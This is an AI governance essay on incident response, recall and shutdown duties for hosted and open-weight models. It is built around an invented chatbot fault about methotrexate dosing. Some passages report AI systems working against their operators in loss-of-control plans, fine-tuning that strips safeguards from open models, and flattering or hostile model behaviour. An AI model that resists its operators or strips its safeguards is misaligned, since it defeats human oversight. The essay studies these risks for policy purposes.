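| China's April 2023 draft | Circumstantial, for retraining | Older content rules, recent incidents, deterrence |
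| China's final rules | None | Industry objections and economic aims |
| GDPR right to correction | None; the right is older than chatbots | Experience with databases |
| Attorneys general's letter | Weak circumstantial | Consumer law, deaths, OpenAI's account of its rollback |
| AI Act, Articles 20 and 93 | None | The EU's template for product laws |
| FTC deletion orders | None | Companies had misused the underlying data |
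| California's SB 1047 | None; its definitions describe training accurately | Fear of catastrophic harm |
| California's SB 53 | None | The veto of SB 1047 and expert advice |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | The OpenAI incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | None; an order needs no known repair | Fear of catastrophic harm |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | None | A preference for checks before release and emergency powers |

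## Which duties can developers carry out?

An invented case can show how far developers are able to carry out these duties. People with rheumatoid arthritis normally take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. Suppose a hosted chatbot answers 20,000 questions a day about methotrexate, and one answer in 200 wrongly tells an arthritis patient to take the drug daily. That makes about 100 dangerous answers a day. A pharmacist notices one and writes to the developer on a Monday morning. The developer also publishes an open-weight version of the model, which a clinic software firm has downloaded and fine-tuned.

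The case is fairly easy because the fault concerns a single drug and any pharmacist can recognise a wrong answer. Neither would be true of a fault like flattery.

### Plans for correcting a model in use

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a company could do on such a Monday. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and had catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Most of their measures also suit smaller faults. They sort them into five groups:

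| Correction | Examples from the proposal | Use in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abuser, or keep access only for approved customers | Hospital pharmacists could keep full access |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Little, since one answer can kill |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter answers, limit fine-tuning, shorten the context | Replace answers about the drug with a fixed message |
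| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit tools | Forbid business customers to offer dosing advice |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut its power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Works, but also stops millions of harmless conversations |

The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Within execution, O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which deals with its cause. Remediation may require changes to the model and much testing, including tests for new problems the repair created. A legal deadline of a day or two is therefore reasonable for containment but not for remediation.

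How quickly a developer can respond depends largely on preparation. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving irrelevant answers in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once 3 percent of answers draw complaints, and the head of the security team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. This works only if the company has decided in advance who may shut a model down. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that companies need agreed thresholds and continuous logs to support such decisions.

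Later proposals mostly add detail to this outline. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, tells companies to contain an incident by disabling tools, returning to an earlier model or tightening filters. They should then find the cause, retrain the model and test it before putting it back into service. In the framework's sample division of labour, engineers take the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also gives tasks to the businesses that use a model, which may have to switch off their own applications. It suggests that providers return to "known-safe model checkpoints", though the earlier model may not have been tested on questions about methotrexate.

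Other plans deal with systems that escape human control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) surveys several of them, including two from RAND and one from Apollo Research. He recommends different responses to accidents and to an AI system that works against its operators. For accidents, companies and governments would install circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against a hostile system, they would escalate step by step, cutting power to whole regions in the worst case. Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because that restores the conditions in which the incident began. The same applies to a chatbot provider that removes a filter before correcting the answers it blocks.

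### What the company can do in a day

By Monday evening the company can answer every question about methotrexate with a fixed message that arthritis patients normally take the drug once a week, along with advice to check the label and call a pharmacist. Ordinary code recognises the drug's names, and a small model catches misspellings and descriptions. The filter will also block good answers, for instance to cancer patients, some of whom take methotrexate on several days in a row, but that is acceptable for a week or two.

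The company can also file a first report with a regulator, stating what the chatbot said, which versions are affected and when the filter was turned on.

Staff then use a separate search to find 30,000 earlier questions about the drug and test the filter on them. If it stops all of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one question in 10,000 getting past it, or two a day. A computer can run this test in minutes because it only has to check whether the fixed message appeared. The result doesn't cover questions that the separate search also overlooked, such as those in a language nobody thought of.

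After a day, the company can certify that it has restricted the chatbot and report roughly how well the restriction works. It can't yet say why the model gives the advice, or whether it makes the same mistake with other drugs.

### What it can do in a week

During the week, staff put the same questions to the previous version of the model. If it gives the dangerous advice half as often, a rollback would leave 50 dangerous answers a day, far more than the filter does, and users would lose all the improvements in the new version.

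Staff can also search stored conversations for people who have already received the advice. If the fault has been present for 60 days, they are looking for about 6,000 answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest notifying customers in order of danger, so the company would telephone hospitals and pharmacies first, then write to other businesses and individual users. The company can't reach some users because they have deleted their conversations. People who asked through a pharmacy's app are the pharmacy's customers, so the pharmacy has to warn them.

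By Friday the company can replace the fixed message with something better. The product now retrieves the official methotrexate leaflet, and the model answers from it. Pharmacists spend 100 hours checking 3,000 of these answers, at two minutes each, and find no dangerous ones. At the old rate they would have found about 15, so the improvement is real. But the new rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 20 dangerous answers a day.

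Monday's crude block has stronger evidence than Friday's better answers, because a computer can verify a fixed message, while medical advice needs an expert to check it. A regulator that demanded a certified result within a week would in effect require the company to keep the block.

### What it can do in three months

Three months is enough time to fine-tune the model on correct answers, test it on hundreds of other drugs and let outsiders try to reproduce the error with different wording. If pharmacists spend 1,000 hours checking 30,000 answers and find no dangerous ones, the upper limit on dangerous answers falls to two a day, and the company can reasonably lift the block.

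The company still can't certify that the fault has gone for good. Fine-tuning often hides a behaviour without removing it, and the company's next model will be trained on different data and may make the same mistake. The company can promise to keep the 30,000 questions and test every later version on them before release, much as curl's developers rerun their test for the token leak.

If the corrected model still fails too often, the company can leave the block in place for years, because patients can find the dose elsewhere. Many faults can't be blocked this way. For example, stopping a chatbot from discussing flattery wouldn't stop it from flattering people. O'Brien and colleagues list as an open question what should happen when a company can't resolve a risk and doesn't expect to for a long time.

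### Copies that remain after a withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI could take back its flattering GPT-4o update but not its open model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from a single site.

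In the methotrexate case, the company can put a warning on the download page on Monday, and can take the file down. It can publish the filter and the leaflet by the end of the week and corrected weights within three months. None of this changes the copy that the clinic software firm is running. The firm wants the correction, but it has to hear about the problem, repeat its own fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also warns that users may never adopt such an update. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a company that itself releases open-weight models.

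At each stage, the company can certify only the file it publishes. It might report that the new weights gave no dangerous answers in 30,000 tests and that people had downloaded them 40,000 times, but it wouldn't know how many old copies were still answering patients.

Licences give developers little control over a model once its weights are public. Many developers publish weights under permissive licences, which give everyone broad and unconditional rights to use, change and pass on the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that such licences leave little room for restrictions on later use. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) discusses why a developer might want to change the terms afterwards, for instance because of unforeseen uses or safeguards that proved too weak. Even a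 successful revocation would only give the developer a legal claim against people it could find, and existing copies of the model would still work.

Developers have a better chance of finding altered versions that people publish. Researchers can sometimes infer which model a version descends from, or recognise a watermark in its weights, though a determined person can defeat both methods. A hosting site could use these methods to put the methotrexate warning on the page of every known descendant, but it would not be able to find private copies.

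### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Developers who can't change a model after release can try to build in safeguards that survive other people's changes. The evidence so far is mixed. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. They report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned to switch off safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

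The earlier experiments on retraining suggest that filtering the training data has done better. Casper and colleagues find that it works when developers leave out a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to use it on OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. In the most successful experiment, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents.

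None of these safeguards would have prevented the methotrexate error. They are designed to keep dangerous abilities away from people who want them, but the clinics want correct information and the model's information is wrong. Leaving out documents about methotrexate would probably make the answers worse.

Developers of open-weight models could get something close to a recall by encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with their authorisation, which they could refuse for a faulty version. Tse and colleagues consider this promising, but nobody has demonstrated it on a leading model. It would also take away much of what people value in open weights, since the developer could cut off any user.

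A simpler option is to delay publishing the weights. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners test the model, then offered hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the hosted stage, a developer has every power listed in O'Brien and colleagues' table. A few months of real users' questions about medicines might well reveal the methotrexate error while the company could still correct it for everybody.

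### Who is responsible for an altered model?

Suppose the clinic software firm's version gives the dangerous advice more often than the original. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has duties as its "provider", and somebody who alters the model may become a provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

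Very few modifications come near that threshold. If the company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and the firm fine-tuned it on 100 million, the firm used roughly 1/150,000 of the original compute. The firm would not become the model's provider, although it might have duties under other rules as the seller of a medical product.

The threshold spares hospitals and small firms from obligations meant for the largest AI companies. But it is a poor measure of danger, because the 6,000 programming tasks that made GPT-4o hostile would have been far less than a third of its training. Tse and colleagues describe a broader test in the EU's code of practice, based on whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful alterations.

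Courts would also have trouble with it. Monique Bhargava, the lawyer TechTarget interviewed about the AI Kill Switch Act, says that when a company fine-tunes a supplier's model and harm follows, somebody has to trace the cause through the model, the added data and the way the company managed both. She advises settling liability by contract. Under Tsalidis's model bill, the developer, the firm that adapted the model and the clinic that used it could each have to pay an injured patient in full if they contributed to the harm, and would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would void contracts that shift the developer's share onto its customers. This would be better for patients, who wouldn't have to work out which company to sue, but hard on developers of open weights.

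### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The obstacle to withdrawing a hosted model is that people come to depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had become attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) later said that subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative writing to another model.

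On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so two weeks later, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers and most users couldn't choose it. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so 0.1 percent was still several hundred thousand people. Shortly before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people who were trying to recreate the model.

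The retirement of GPT-4o shows what pressure a provider would face during a recall, although OpenAI did not retire the model as a safety measure. Users liked the model for a quality close to the fault that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April 2025, so the users a recall was meant to protect might well demand the model back.

Businesses often choose a fixed version of a model and test their prompts and software against it, so even an improved model can break something. OpenAI therefore kept GPT-4o available to developers through its programming interface after removing it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations turn older models back on for a limited period while they adapt. These periods can be short. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its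 launch.

In the methotrexate case, correcting only the newest version therefore isn't enough. A pharmacy chain may have built its app on last spring's model, which will keep giving the dangerous advice until someone changes it. Replacing that model overnight could break the app. The developer can instead put the Monday filter in front of every version, which changes only the answers about methotrexate, and then set a date by which customers must move to corrected weights.

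*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that correcting or shutting down a model also conflicts with researchers' need for stable models, because they can't repeat one another's experiments once the old behaviour is gone.

O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to be reluctant to act once customers depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other products to rely on it. A company that pulls an established model may lose customers to less careful competitors, and a contractual service guarantee may push it to restore the model too early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow for emergency corrections, and that customers in critical fields keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software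 or a person. The pharmacy chain could send questions about doses to a pharmacist by telephone. This fallback costs money every day and may fail if nobody practises it, but without one the provider has to choose between the harm to patients from a faulty model and the harm from withdrawing it.

### The duties compared

| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Yes, within a day. The provider has the logs and knows the versions. | Yes, for incidents it hears about. It can't see how people use their copies. |
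| Mitigate by a deadline | Usually. A filter takes a day if the fault has a recognisable subject, and otherwise the provider can restrict a feature. | Only in part. It can publish a warning, a filter or new weights, but users decide whether to install them. |
| Remove a fault permanently | No. It can show a low rate in one version and repeat the test on later ones. | No. Other people's fine-tuning can also bring the fault back. |
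| Keep a rollback version | Yes, if it stores the weights, prompts, filters and settings together. The old version may have the same fault. | Yes. Old files are easy to keep, but the developer can't make anyone return to them. |
| Notify users and business customers | Mostly. It can reach its own customers, who must warn theirs. | Partly. It can post notices and write to known users, but many downloaders are anonymous. |
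| Withdraw | Yes, though customers need fallbacks and may demand the model back. | Only from its own page. Other sites may keep copies and altered versions. |
| Recall | Yes, by disabling the model. Advice already given needs separate warnings. | No. It would need the cooperation of everyone who has a copy. |
| Shut down | Yes, within hours if it has decided who may do it. | No, except for copies on its own computers. |

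*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar division from a wider survey. It rates 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models while people use them, and finds that 15 rely on technology that large providers already sell or use. The ratings cover whether the technology exists, not how well it resists attack. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but controls on the surrounding platform can persist. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade them.

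A duty to keep old versions could also conflict with other laws. If a regulator orders a company to delete a model because its training data was unlawful, the company can't keep a copy for emergencies, so a rollback rule would need an exception for such orders.

### The case for outcome duties

An outcome duty gives companies a reason to be careful before release, when they can still prevent the harm for everyone. Suppose a thorough test of medical advice costs the methotrexate company $2 million and lowers the chance of releasing a fault like this one from 10 to 2 percent. If the company has to pay $100 million whenever such a fault harms patients, the test saves it $8 million on average in payments, so it will run the test without being told to. Under a process duty that doesn't mention medical advice, it could skip the test without breaking any rule.

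The company also knows far more about its model than any regulator and can find precautions that no rule lists. Tsalidis's bill reflects this by providing that compliance with regulations or industry standards doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Equal liability would also reduce the problem that worried O'Brien and colleagues, since a careless competitor would have to pay for its own failures.

The incentive works only if the company can affect the result. If it had a duty never to repeat the methotrexate advice, its only safe course would be to stop discussing the drug. If the same duty covered every medicine, the company would probably stop answering medical questions, and people who now get useful advice would lose it. Liability is also weak against the largest harms, because a bankrupt company can't pay. It is weak, too, against harms that nobody can trace to a particular answer.

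### The case for process duties

Companies can meet process duties, and regulators can check whether they have. An inspector could establish from the company's records in an afternoon when the pharmacist's letter arrived, when the company turned on the filter, whom it warned and how many answers the pharmacists examined. Nobody has to wait for a death or argue about its cause. The duties also apply equally to hosted and open-weight developers where both have the same powers, for example in testing before release and reporting what they learn.

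Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies release patches much faster. AI developers may not have a patch to release, but publicity could make them contain a fault sooner.

The weakness is that a company can complete every step while patients still receive dangerous advice, much as Waymo put new software on every car and still had cars entering closed lanes. Plans are especially easy to supply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50 percent for its incident procedures, partly because Anthropic wrote "we will develop" them and was vague about what it would do after a serious breach of its safeguards. Outsiders can evidently grade such a document, but a better grade would not have shown that the procedures work. Regulators could instead ask for drills in which a company has to block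 a chosen subject across all versions of its models while an inspector times it.

For hosted models, a rule could combine the two kinds of duty by requiring the company to keep the methotrexate block in place until the rate of dangerous answers, measured in tests of a stated size, falls below a stated limit. The company can always comply by leaving the block on, and it has a commercial reason to improve the model so that it can remove the block. For open weights, the same rule would have to apply before publication. Once the clinics have their copies, the company can have a duty to warn them promptly and provide a better version, but not to achieve a result that depends on what they install.
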